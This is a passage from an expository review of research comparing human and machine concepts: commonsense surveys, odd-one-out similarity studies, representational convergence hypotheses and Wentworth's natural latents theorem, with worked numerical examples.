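Nguyen and colleagues also used each model to simulate a whole population. If a model says "yes" with a probability of 0.9, they treat this as a society in which 90 per cent of people say "yes". They then score each statement instead of each respondent. With $d$ as the share of people who agree with a statement, its consensus is

$$c = 2 \times |d - 0.5|,$$

which is 0 when opinion is evenly split and 1 when it is unanimous. Its awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority, and its commonsensicality is again the geometric mean.

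For the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 thought most others would. This gives a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95 and an overall score of 0.83. In the population simulated with GPT-3.5, 95 per cent agreed but only 40 per cent expected others to, which gives an overall score of 0.60.

The simulated scores correlated with the human ones at 0.43 at best, and at only 0.13 for GPT-4o. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the human raters into two random halves, whose scores correlated at 0.60. This correlation is moderate mostly because each half contains only about 11 ratings per statement, so chance has a large effect on the scores. The researchers attribute it instead to how varied human common sense is, but with thousands of raters, the two halves would give nearly identical scores even for statements that divided people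 evenly.

For the same reason, a model could reach a correlation higher than 0.60. The researchers compared the models with the full sample, which is less noisy than half of it. By a standard correction for this kind of noise, a model that perfectly matched the true state of opinion could reach about 0.87, so the best models did worse than the comparison with 0.60 suggests.

But a model with a low correlation may still be able to predict what people think. It may assign a very high probability to most people accepting a statement without predicting that almost everyone accepts it, and this method can't distinguish that probability from the predicted share of people. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes the problem worse by pushing models' answers towards certainty. Asking a model directly what percentage of people would agree would better test how well it predicts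 opinion.

### Whose agreement

Each person's own rating counted towards the majority they were scored against, which gave people an advantage over the models, but one too small to explain the main result. The researchers checked this by adding each model's vote to the majority before scoring it. Mixtral's score rose from 82.3 to 83.6 per cent and GPT-5's from 75.7 to 77.0, and the order of the models hardly changed. By average score, only one more model, an earlier GPT-4 Turbo, would have passed the human median.

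The choice of people is a more serious limitation. Nearly all lived in the United States, about 80 per cent were white, over 60 per cent had at least a four-year degree, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by almost two to one. A model that disagreed with this majority might agree with the majority in Lagos or Seoul, or in a more conservative American sample. The method can use any population, which is a strength, but readers can't interpret its scores without knowing which population was used.

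Language models match the opinions of some populations better than others. In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's answers with people's answers to international surveys. The model's default answers were closest to those from the United States and some European and South American countries. When it was asked to answer like someone from a particular country, its answers moved closer to that country's opinions but sometimes relied on stereotypes.

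Culture can also affect how people think about physical space. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, often describe one object as uphill of another where an English speaker would say it is on the left. In experiments reported in 1998, Eric Pederson and colleagues had people memorise a row of toy animals, turn round and rebuild it on another table. Dutch speakers mostly kept the left-to-right order, while Tzeltal speakers mostly kept the compass direction. Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman later found that changing the landmarks around American students could change which of the two they kept, so language may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, people can describe a scene without using "left", and a network with no neat direction for "left" in its activations could still represent space as some people do.

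### Objects and norms

A single shared framework is therefore a better-supported goal for objects than for social norms. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, human scores for factual statements averaged 9.4 points higher than those for opinions, and statements about the physical world scored higher than those about social life. The theory of core knowledge gives a reason to expect agreement about objects in particular, if infants everywhere begin with similar expectations. None of the evidence about toy animals suggests that any group of people lacks the idea of a lasting, solid object.

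Disagreements about objects are also easier to resolve. People who disagree about where a dropped ball will land can watch one fall, and most would then accept the result. No similar observation would settle a disagreement about "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love", another statement in the collection. It would be useful to show raters the relevant evidence and ask them again. If a disagreement disappeared, it probably came from a mistake that a model need not copy. If it remained, a single right answer would misrepresent some raters' views.

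The evidence for this division is still fairly thin. A gap of 9.4 points is modest, and many social statements are uncontroversial, such as "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", which 89 per cent of raters accepted. Aphorisms and political claims make up nearly a third of the collection, and disagreement about those is poor evidence of whether people agree on physical facts. The collection also isn't designed to test the most basic beliefs about objects, such as that a ball behind a screen still exists, which people seldom have reason to write down.

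Models do not necessarily do best where the right answer is clearest. Almost all the models in Nguyen and colleagues' study agreed with people more on physical statements than on social ones, whereas the models Ivanova tested on EWoK did worst on physical and spatial relations. The results probably differ because the tests require different things. A model can learn that "Plants cannot survive without light" from text that says so, but EWoK's spatial items describe particular arrangements that the model has to work out.

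For norms, a more sensible goal is a model that can predict what a given community expects, including where its members disagree. The awareness question is a start, but it refers only to "most people". Researchers could improve it by naming the community, asking the model what share of its members agree, and comparing the model's estimate with a survey of them.

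## Whether models and people group things alike

A survey of common sense compares people and models on whole statements, such as "Plants cannot survive without light". Similarity judgments test how people and models group the things in those statements. Most people would say that a lizard is more like a dog than a fern, even if the lizard and the fern are the same green, and a model that shared their concept of an animal should judge them the same way. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems treat the same items as similar or different. Researchers can measure it without knowing what any single number inside a network represents.

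### From odd ones out to a map of objects

The usual test is to show someone three items and ask for the odd one out. In an example from *VICE* (2022), the items are a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car most similar, perhaps because both are manufactured. There is no correct answer, but many such choices together show which differences matter to people.

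Many studies use THINGS, a set of 1,854 objects. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 4.7 million choices in which 12,340 people picked the odd one out of three of these objects. People often disagree about which object that is, so *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) estimates that even the best possible model would predict only about 67 per cent of the choices, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

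An algorithm then gives every object a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until they predict the choices as well as possible. From the lists for objects $i$ and $j$ it calculates a similarity $s_{ij}$. The chance that someone picks $k$ as the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

If the suit and the car have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs have 0, people should pick the flamingo about 79 per cent of the time.

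The algorithm also keeps most of the numbers near zero, so each position in the list, or *dimension*, applies strongly to only some objects. Researchers can then name a dimension after the objects that score highest on it. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for 66 dimensions behind people's judgments. The names include "food-related", "animal-related", "red" and "tubular". A few, such as "oriented or many things", are hard to interpret.

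### Same neighbours, different distances

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) is a common way to compare two systems. It measures the distance between every pair of items in each system, then checks whether pairs that are far apart in one are also far apart in the other. The table gives invented distances for four items.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Horse and cow | 2 | 1 |
| Car and lorry | 1 | 2 |
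| Horse and car | 5 | 6 |
| Horse and lorry | 6 | 4 |
| Cow and car | 7 | 5 |
| Cow and lorry | 8 | 3 |

People and the model both group the horse with the cow and the car with the lorry. But people place the horse nearest to the vehicles, perhaps because it also carries passengers, whereas the model places the cow nearest to the lorry, perhaps because both are bulky.

For RSA, each column ranks the six pairs from nearest to farthest. The two ranks differ by 1 for each of the first two pairs, by 3 for horse and car and for cow and lorry, and by 0 for the rest. With $d$ as the difference and $n$ as the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

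$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.43,$$

where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation.

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* ignores the distances and compares only which items are closest. If $N_k^X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in system $X$, the overlap for $m$ items is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}.$$

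With one neighbour per item, the model's groupings match people's perfectly, for a score of 1. With two, the score is only 0.5, below the 0.67 average for unrelated arrangements of four items. Two systems can therefore have the same nearest neighbours and still differ on most of the distances.

The odd-one-out task would also miss this disagreement. Any three of these items include two from the same group, so people and the model would always pick the same odd one out. Only triplets drawn from three separate groups could reveal the difference.

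### Language models as judges of similarity

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave language models the odd-one-out task and collected 4.7 million choices about the 1,854 objects. The models included ChatGPT-3.5, which takes only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes pictures. The same kind of algorithm gave 66 dimensions for the models, many of them easy to name, such as "animal-related". Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, say the models' arrangement strongly matches both the human arrangement and activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, including faces and places.

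The match between the arrangements is better evidence of human-like grouping than the interpretable dimensions are. The algorithm favours dimensions that people can interpret, so it would probably find some in the choices of any system that sorts objects sensibly. The dimensions also come from the models' answers, not their internal states, so they may not correspond to any quantity the models use.

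Models still group things differently from people, and some of the difference seems to involve the senses. Xinhua (2025) reported that models with vision made choices more consistent with people's than the other models did. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared about 4,442 word meanings and found that models trained on text alone did not recover the features that people associate with sensing and moving.

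Studdiford and colleagues tested 77 open models on 128 of the objects and found less benefit from vision. Training on pictures and the number of parameters both had limited influence on how closely a model's arrangement matched people's. Training to follow instructions was among the strongest predictors of a good match. The researchers gave every model the objects' names, so models trained on pictures had less opportunity to use that training. Instruction-trained models may have done better partly because they are better at answering in the required form.

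### Concepts derived from descriptions

A model may organise concepts internally better or worse than its answers suggest, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, examined the internal states of Llama-3-70B. They showed it examples of descriptions paired with words, then gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it produce the word. It gave the exact word 79.5 per cent of the time with one example and 89.5 per cent with 24.

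The researchers used the model's internal state after each description to represent the concept, then compared how the concepts were arranged relative to one another when the model was given different examples. The arrangement after one example had a similarity of 0.80 to the arrangement after 120, and this rose to 0.97 after 24 examples. The relations among concepts therefore stayed much the same whatever the examples were.

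*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reported that people arranged concepts consistently across different tasks, such as listing an object's features and choosing the most similar word, but the language models of the time did not. The later finding by Xu, Zhang and colleagues looks like progress, but it is compatible with the earlier one because they changed the examples and kept the same task.

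Their arrangement also predicted people's judgments better than older methods did. Its similarities had a rank correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, against 0.46 for FastText, which learns a fixed list of numbers for each word. It correctly predicted 52.4 per cent of the odd-one-out choices about THINGS, and FastText predicted 43.5 per cent. If 67 per cent is the best possible score, the Llama arrangement scored a little over halfway between guessing and that limit. People had made their choices from pictures, though, so part of the shortfall may come from comparing pictures with descriptions.

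### How the comparison changes similarity

All these methods give each pair of objects one fixed similarity, but people's judgments depend on what else they are considering. In 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported an experiment in which people chose the country most like Austria. They chose Sweden most often when the alternatives were Poland and Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, they chose Hungary most often, presumably because Sweden and Norway now formed a Scandinavian group.

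*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build this flexibility into a model. One example uses pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, leaving two vehicles. When the context is a picture of a deer, people pick the canoe, leaving the two pictures with animals.

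Their model gives images $i$ and $j$ lists of numbers $x_i$ and $x_j$, and calculates the similarity in context $c$ as

$$s_{ij|c} = x_i^{\top} A_c\, x_j.$$

The matrix $A_c$ weights each feature according to the context picture. For the deer, it gives more weight to features that indicate animals and less to features that indicate vehicles. Weighting features this way improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15 per cent over a model that ignored the context.

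The test overstates how naturally people's odd-one-out choices shift, because participants never picked an odd one out. They saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers then grouped those two with a picture the person had not chosen, and counted the unchosen one as odd. This design made the choices depend on the central picture. Tversky's result is more direct evidence that context matters, and it means no single table of distances can match people's judgments in every situation. The distances from THINGS are best understood as averages over many third objects.

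### Training vision models towards human groupings

Vision models tend to agree with people more about closely related things, such as breeds of dog, than about broad categories. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) examined which categories an image classifier confuses. A classifier that groups things as people do should mistake an apple for another fruit more often than for a motorcycle, but most of this classifier's mistakes were between things that people put in different categories. It seemed to rely on visual traits such as colour. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that one standard classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits, which shared their textures, colours or backgrounds.

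Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained models to group pictures more as people do. Human judgments are too expensive to collect for millions of pictures, so they used a second model as a stand-in:

1. They took a large vision model, the teacher, and learned one linear transformation of its representations that best predicted people's choices on THINGS, including how uncertain people were. A penalty kept the transformation simple, so that it preserved fine distinctions.
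2. They applied the teacher to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and sorted the pictures into clusters. From these they made triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
3. The teacher gave a probability for each possible odd one out, and they trained other vision models, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. A second penalty kept each student close to its original state.

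To test the student models, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet, which required distinctions at different levels of abstraction. The table gives the range of the models' scores and how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Kind of triplet | Before training (%) | After training (%) | One person against the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
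| Three broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

A model can score higher than a person because the correct answer is defined as the one most people chose, and individuals sometimes disagree with the majority. The trained models therefore represent average opinion better than they represent any particular person's. The largest gains were for broad categories, as expected, because the training triplets contrast one cluster with another.

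The students' gains went beyond copying the teacher. The students became less certain on the triplets that people took longer to answer. In a further study of triplets on which a trained student and a comparison model disagreed, every participant agreed with the student more often than with the other model. Training also improved classification accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset when only one labelled example per category was available. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

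The drawbacks are less well measured. In the other eight combinations, training towards human judgments brought no improvement. Muttenthaler and colleagues also acknowledge that their method ignores context and cultural differences, and that a model may copy people's mistakes. For example, if people think of a whale as a fish, a model trained on their choices will be worse at biology.

### Do capable models converge on one representation?

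Training on human judgments would matter less if capable models came to group things the way people do even without it. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on one representation as they become more capable, even if their data and tasks differ. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's idea that the things people see are like shadows of a deeper reality. They argue that pictures and text come from the same world, so a network that models either well enough will end up modelling that world.

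"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared the pictures that vision models represent as most similar with the captions that language models represent as most similar. The overlap was greater for more capable language models. The highest overlap was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison on 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of models. They pointed out two ways in which larger models can appear more alike by accident. The first affects measures that use all the distances, such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a relative of RSA. When two networks describe each item with many numbers, the items can look similarly arranged even if the networks are unrelated. For two sets of random numbers, the expected CKA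 is roughly $w/(m+w)$, with $m$ items and $w$ numbers per item. A thousand items with a thousand random numbers each would score about 0.5. Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids most of this problem, because its chance level for $k$ neighbours is $k/(m-1)$, however many numbers describe each item. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, that is about 0.01.

The second problem is the choice of layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 40-layer models give 1,600 chances of a high score, compared with 100 for two 10-layer models.

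To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, applied the same shuffle to every layer, and again took the highest score. Repeating this gave a threshold $\tau$ that chance alone would exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Measures of the distances between close neighbours showed no agreement. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. A correlation of 0.45 is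 well above zero, so their data weaken the case for global convergence without ruling it out.

### Disputes about the correction

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. The paper adds a measure that is global but ignores distances, the overlap between *minimum spanning trees*. A minimum spanning tree connects all the items using links with the shortest possible total length. The overlap between these trees also increased with capability after the correction, which suggests that models agree on more than immediate neighbours. Agreement weakened at both the local and global scales when the researchers required the lengths of the shared links to match.

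The worked example shows a weakness in the new measure. People's tree links horse to cow, car to lorry and horse to car. The model's tree has the first two links, but joins cow to lorry instead of horse to car. Both shared links are between nearest neighbours, so the overlap does not show how the groups relate. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in real models, where about 88 per cent of the shared links were between nearest neighbours. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but did not clearly increase with model size.

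Shi and colleagues also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend. The threshold comes from the highest score that shuffled captions produce in any pair of layers. The layers that score highest by chance may not be the ones where the models really agree, so one layer with a high chance score can raise the threshold for the whole model. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, correcting the score did not reverse the trend.

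This is a good reason to choose layers before measuring, but it is not yet evidence of global convergence, and Shi and colleagues claim only that the question remains open. Nearest-neighbour overlap also depends on such choices. Koepke and colleagues found that it drops sharply when researchers add many more pictures but keep the number of neighbours the same. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the comparison becoming finer. Among a thousand pictures, the ten nearest to a beagle may be various dogs, while among a million they may all be beagles in the same pose. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of pictures, overlap stayed nearly stable.

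### Predictors that become more alike

Most of this evidence comes from models that represent pictures or text, not from models that predict the effects of actions. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested world models for five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze and pushing an object. Each model combined a fixed, ready-made vision encoder with a newly trained predictor. The encoders differed, but all the predictors had the same design.

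The researchers used one successful model as a reference and measured the nearest-neighbour overlap between its predictor and those of other models during training. Predictors that used the encoders SigLIP and MAE, both transformers, became more like the reference in most tasks, but one that used ResNet, an older type of network, did not. Similarity between the encoders alone does not explain the increase. After one round of training, the predictors usually overlapped less than the encoders did, and by the tenth round their overlap had often risen again without the predictors becoming more like their own encoders.

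They also joined the early layers of one predictor to the later layers of another, using a small trained network to convert the output of the first into input for the second. Several combinations could still plan well. This is stronger evidence of a shared structure than overlap alone, because the later layers had to use what the earlier ones supplied, although the converting network may account for part of the result.

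Similarity to the reference predictor did not reliably predict skill. The predictor that used a larger version of the reference encoder was more similar to the reference than the one that used SigLIP, but it solved the maze only 72 per cent of the time, while the SigLIP predictor solved it every time. The predictors shared a design, a training goal and simulated worlds, so the experiment does not show that they would agree with a very different predictor. It also included no human judgments.

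### Why agreement among models is not agreement with people

Models can share a way of grouping things that people do not use. If several models place lizards near ferns because both are green, their agreement is not evidence that they have a concept of an animal. All the vision models that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested did poorly on broad categories before training on human judgments. After that training, the models became much more like one another, but only because they had learned from the same teacher model. More capable models do not necessarily group things more as people do. Studdiford and colleagues found that a model's size had little influence on how well it matched people.

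Ramidi and Scharp suggest that models may agree because their data reflect human bodies, interests and surroundings. People wrote the text, took the photographs and chose what was worth describing, so models could agree without discovering the structure of reality. This explanation is in one way more encouraging for shared concepts than the Platonic one, because it gives a reason to expect models to group things as people in particular do. That reason would be much weaker for a world model that learned mainly from robot sensors or simulations.

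Even a perfect match with people's distances would not establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain internal state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. The correlation alone does not determine whether the state represents dogs, with occasional mistakes, or represents "dog or badly lit horse". Similarly, in the worked example, a system that recognised only fields and roads could put the horse with the cow and the car with the lorry, as people do. Testing it on pictures of a cow on a road would show that it was grouping by background.

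Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, which similarity measures do not examine. In V-JEPA 2, for example, the encoder retained information about whether a closed box contained a ball, but the predictor mostly failed to use it. A comparison based on the encoder alone could have shown a human-like arrangement of full and empty boxes in a model that did not predict the ball would be there when the box opened.

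The odd-one-out studies also leave out most of what a world model has to represent, because people in them judged only still pictures or the names of things. Researchers could instead ask people and video models to group short clips, including a ball passing behind a screen and a train passing through a tunnel. If a model grouped those two together because it represents objects as still existing while hidden, changing the part of its internal state that produces the grouping should also change where it predicts the ball and train will reappear.

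## When one system's concepts can be translated into another's

A model that groups things as people do may still have no variable that matches a person's idea of an animal. Translating a concept from one system to another requires a rule that computes the concept's value in the first system from the internal state of the second. A system's *ontology* is the set of things and properties it uses to model the world. If two systems have different ontologies, such a rule may not exist.

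### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A football contains more than a trillion trillion molecules, but a goalkeeper needs only a few facts about it, such as its position, speed and spin. The rest of the detail has almost no effect on anything at the other end of the pitch. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, uses the word *abstraction* for a summary of this kind, which keeps the information about one chunk of the world that matters far away from it. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* combines three claims:

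1. For most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
2. A wide range of minds and machines learn approximately the same summaries.
3. Most human concepts, such as tree, pencil and apple, are summaries of this kind.

The first claim has the best support, since science could hardly work if predicting a football's motion required data on every molecule. But the first claim could be true without the second, if the same football had several equally good summaries and different systems learned different ones. The third could also be false even if the other two were true. Many students believe that a ball leaving a curved tube keeps curving, so at least some human ideas are not good summaries of what happens. All three claims must be true to give us a reason to expect human concepts in an AI system.

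Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, distinguish this general hypothesis from a narrower mathematical one, which identifies natural abstractions with information repeated across many parts of the world. They criticise the research programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Since then, Wentworth and David Lorell have used the idea of repeated information to prove a theorem about translation.

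### Two agents with the same predictions

In *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, predict the same data, which they divide into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. For example, $X_1$ could be the frames of a video before a ball goes behind a screen, and $X_2$ the frames after it comes out. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of the two parts, but Alice explains the data with a hidden variable $\Lambda^A$ and Bob with a different one, $\Lambda^B$. Equal predictions alone do not guarantee that one variable can be translated into the other, as with Kepler's and Newton's methods for a planet's orbit.

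The theorem adds two conditions. The first is *independence*, which Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. For someone who knows the variable, neither part of the data gives any further information about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The second is *recoverability*, or redundancy in their terms. Either part alone is enough to work out the variable:

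$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading anywhere in the container, and for someone who knows the temperature, the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in a distant region.

Bob's variable has to meet only the independence condition, while Alice's has to meet both. Her variable is then a function of his, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can in principle calculate hers. This is because independence means that Bob's variable contains everything the two parts of the data have in common. That includes Alice's variable, since each part determines it.

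This argument doesn't use the independence condition on Alice's variable, which ensures that her variable fully explains how the parts are connected. Without that condition, a variable that always equals 7 would qualify, since it can be recovered from any data and translated into any ontology. If Bob's variable can also be recovered from each part, the translation works in both directions.

### Two thousand coin flips

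Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the first half of the theorem with a biased coin. In a version with Alice and Bob, the two parts of the data are two batches of 1,000 flips. Neither knows the coin's bias, which is its probability of landing heads, and both consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Bob's variable is the bias, and Alice's is whichever side came up more often in the first batch.

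Bob's variable meets the independence condition exactly, because the flips of a coin with a known bias do not affect one another. Alice's variable can be recovered exactly from the first batch and nearly always from the second. If the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, for example, both batches will almost certainly contain more heads than tails. The second batch is a poor guide only if the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the difficult cases lie roughly between 0.47 and 0.53, which is 6 per cent of the range. In those cases the second batch leaves about one bit of uncertainty about Alice's variable, the same as for a fair coin flip. The average over the whole range is therefore about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

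The theorem turns these errors into a limit on how much uncertainty about Alice's variable remains for someone who knows Bob's. With $\epsilon_{\text{ind}}$ as the error in independence and $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$ as the error in recoverability, the limit is

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \epsilon_{\text{ind}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{rec}} = 0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}.$$

Someone who knew nothing about the coin would have a full bit of uncertainty, so the bias gives a good translation of the majority.

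The reverse translation fails because knowing the majority does not make the batches independent. If the first batch contained 900 heads, the second probably contained about 900 too, and "mostly heads" leaves that out. The bias is closer to being a natural latent, but only if Alice and Bob round it. No finite number of flips reveals its exact value. Coarser rounding makes the bias easier to recover from each batch but leaves the batches less independent.

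Translation can also fail completely. Suppose Alice's variable is the bias together with the last flip in the second batch. It still makes the two batches independent, but nobody can recover that flip from the first batch. Bob can use the complete record of the first batch as his variable. This trivially meets the independence condition, because rereading the first batch reveals nothing new about the second. Bob predicts the data exactly as well as Alice, but if the coin is nearly fair, his variable is useless for working out the last flip. Since Bob could equally have chosen the second batch, Alice can guarantee a translation only for what is recoverable from both.

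How Alice and Bob divide the data also matters. A single roll of a die reveals very little about whether the die is biased, so if each of 1,000 rolls counts as a separate part, the bias is not recoverable from any one part. If the parts are two batches of 500 rolls, it is nearly recoverable from either. In a draft from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker condition, that the information must be recoverable after any one part is removed. The bias nearly meets this condition even when each roll is a separate part, because 999 rolls are almost as informative as 1,000.

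### How far the guarantee reaches

Many concepts will not qualify as exact natural latents. An exact natural latent exists only if the same information can be recovered from each part of the data alone, and the parts are independent once that information is known. If a ball rolls behind a screen at a steady speed, its path can be recovered from either the frames before or the frames after. If it may hit a block behind the screen, the earlier frames no longer determine its later direction. Its colour and size can still be recovered from either set of frames, so they are safer candidates for translation than its path.

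Trained networks also differ greatly from ideal reasoners. The theorem is about agents with explicit variables that fully explain how the data are connected, but a network contains only a large collection of numbers, and no set of them may meet the independence condition. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect natural latents in real systems anyway. A natural latent is the smallest variable that makes the parts independent, so a system that must pass information through a narrow channel should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from every part, so a system that must cope with missing data should tend to retain it. The hypothesis is sensible, but V-JEPA 2's predictor, which learned by filling in missing video, still mostly stopped representing a ball once it was hidden.

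Even when a translation exists, it may be impractical to find. If Bob's variable were an encrypted copy of the first batch of flips, it would still determine which side came up more often, but nobody could work out the answer without the key. The theorem sets no limit on how complicated the translation may be, whereas Li and colleagues' definition of a world model requires a simple one. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their result guarantees translation only in principle, and that people would still have to find out which words refer to which variables.

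The assumption of equal predictions is a more serious restriction. The theorem allows small errors in independence and recoverability, but Alice and Bob must agree exactly on the probabilities. People and AI systems often don't, and a system that is better than people at some task presumably predicts something they cannot. However, the predictions have to match only on the data in question. Two systems that disagree about planetary orbits could still agree about whether a ball will come out from behind a screen, and the guarantee could apply to their concepts of the ball.

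Other critics doubt that there is one set of natural concepts for systems to converge on. According to *An Ontology of Representations*, the pressures that shape a system's concepts depend on its scale and how it observes the world. The essay argues that current AI systems are converging on the statistics of a human-sized world as human instruments and theories present it. *Abstractions are not Natural* also disputes that very different systems would arrive at the same summaries.

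Wentworth has replied that systems need to learn from much the same environment, but they don't need the same senses or goals. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet they developed useful concepts of both as their knowledge grew. He expects systems with very different senses to converge only once they are highly capable, and he accepts that it would count against his hypothesis if capable systems with different goals did not converge. The infrared example is a good answer to the claim that an agent's senses permanently fix its concepts. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the scientists who discovered those concepts were all human.

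*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a more cautious position. It compares shared concepts to the similar bodies of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which had very different ancestors but faced similar pressures in the water. Concepts might converge in the same way, then diverge if the systems' design or training changed. The measured agreement between today's models fits this view as well as it fits Wentworth's, since most of these models learned from pictures and text that people made. A capable model trained only on radar or sonar would be a better test of the two views.

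### Unfamiliar and alien concepts

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo astonished expert commentators with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move may have relied on a pattern that no human player had a concept for. If so, players might be able to learn the pattern with effort, or it might be permanently beyond them.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the concepts a machine uses with the concepts people understand. People don't yet understand some of the machine's concepts, but could through effort, translation or a good explanation. *Alien concepts* are those that affect the machine's computation but that people fundamentally cannot understand. An unfamiliar concept is not necessarily alien. For example, an English speaker may need a paragraph to explain the Dutch word *gezelligheid*,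 a kind of cosy sociability, but can learn to use it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that attempts to explain neural networks depend on there being few important alien concepts. They call this the *principle of explanatory optimism*. The strong form is that people can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, given enough time and good tools, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no proof of this conjecture and have not yet defined which systems it covers.

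Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. But a person with enough time could do all the arithmetic of a small network by hand and be no closer to understanding what it was doing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves stress that researchers already know every number in a network without understanding how it works. The comparison therefore does less to support the principle than to show what would need proving, which is that people who can simulate a network can also come to understand it.

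### Whether an untranslatable concept makes sense

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that the idea of a language nobody could translate is incoherent. People can recognize an activity as speech only by interpreting it, so evidence that they couldn't interpret it would also be evidence that it wasn't speech. By the same argument, if nobody could say what a machine's supposed concept was about, there would be no reason to call it a concept.

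The philosophers Cappelen and Dever disagree in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024). They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and traffic logs to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a single factor and gives examples that include some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. No human category covers all three. Cappelen and Dever argue that people could recognise this as intelligent sorting without having a concept that sorts the same way. They add that Davidson's method interprets a speaker by working out the speaker's beliefs and desires, which an AI system may not have, so the method could fail even if the system's outputs had meaning.

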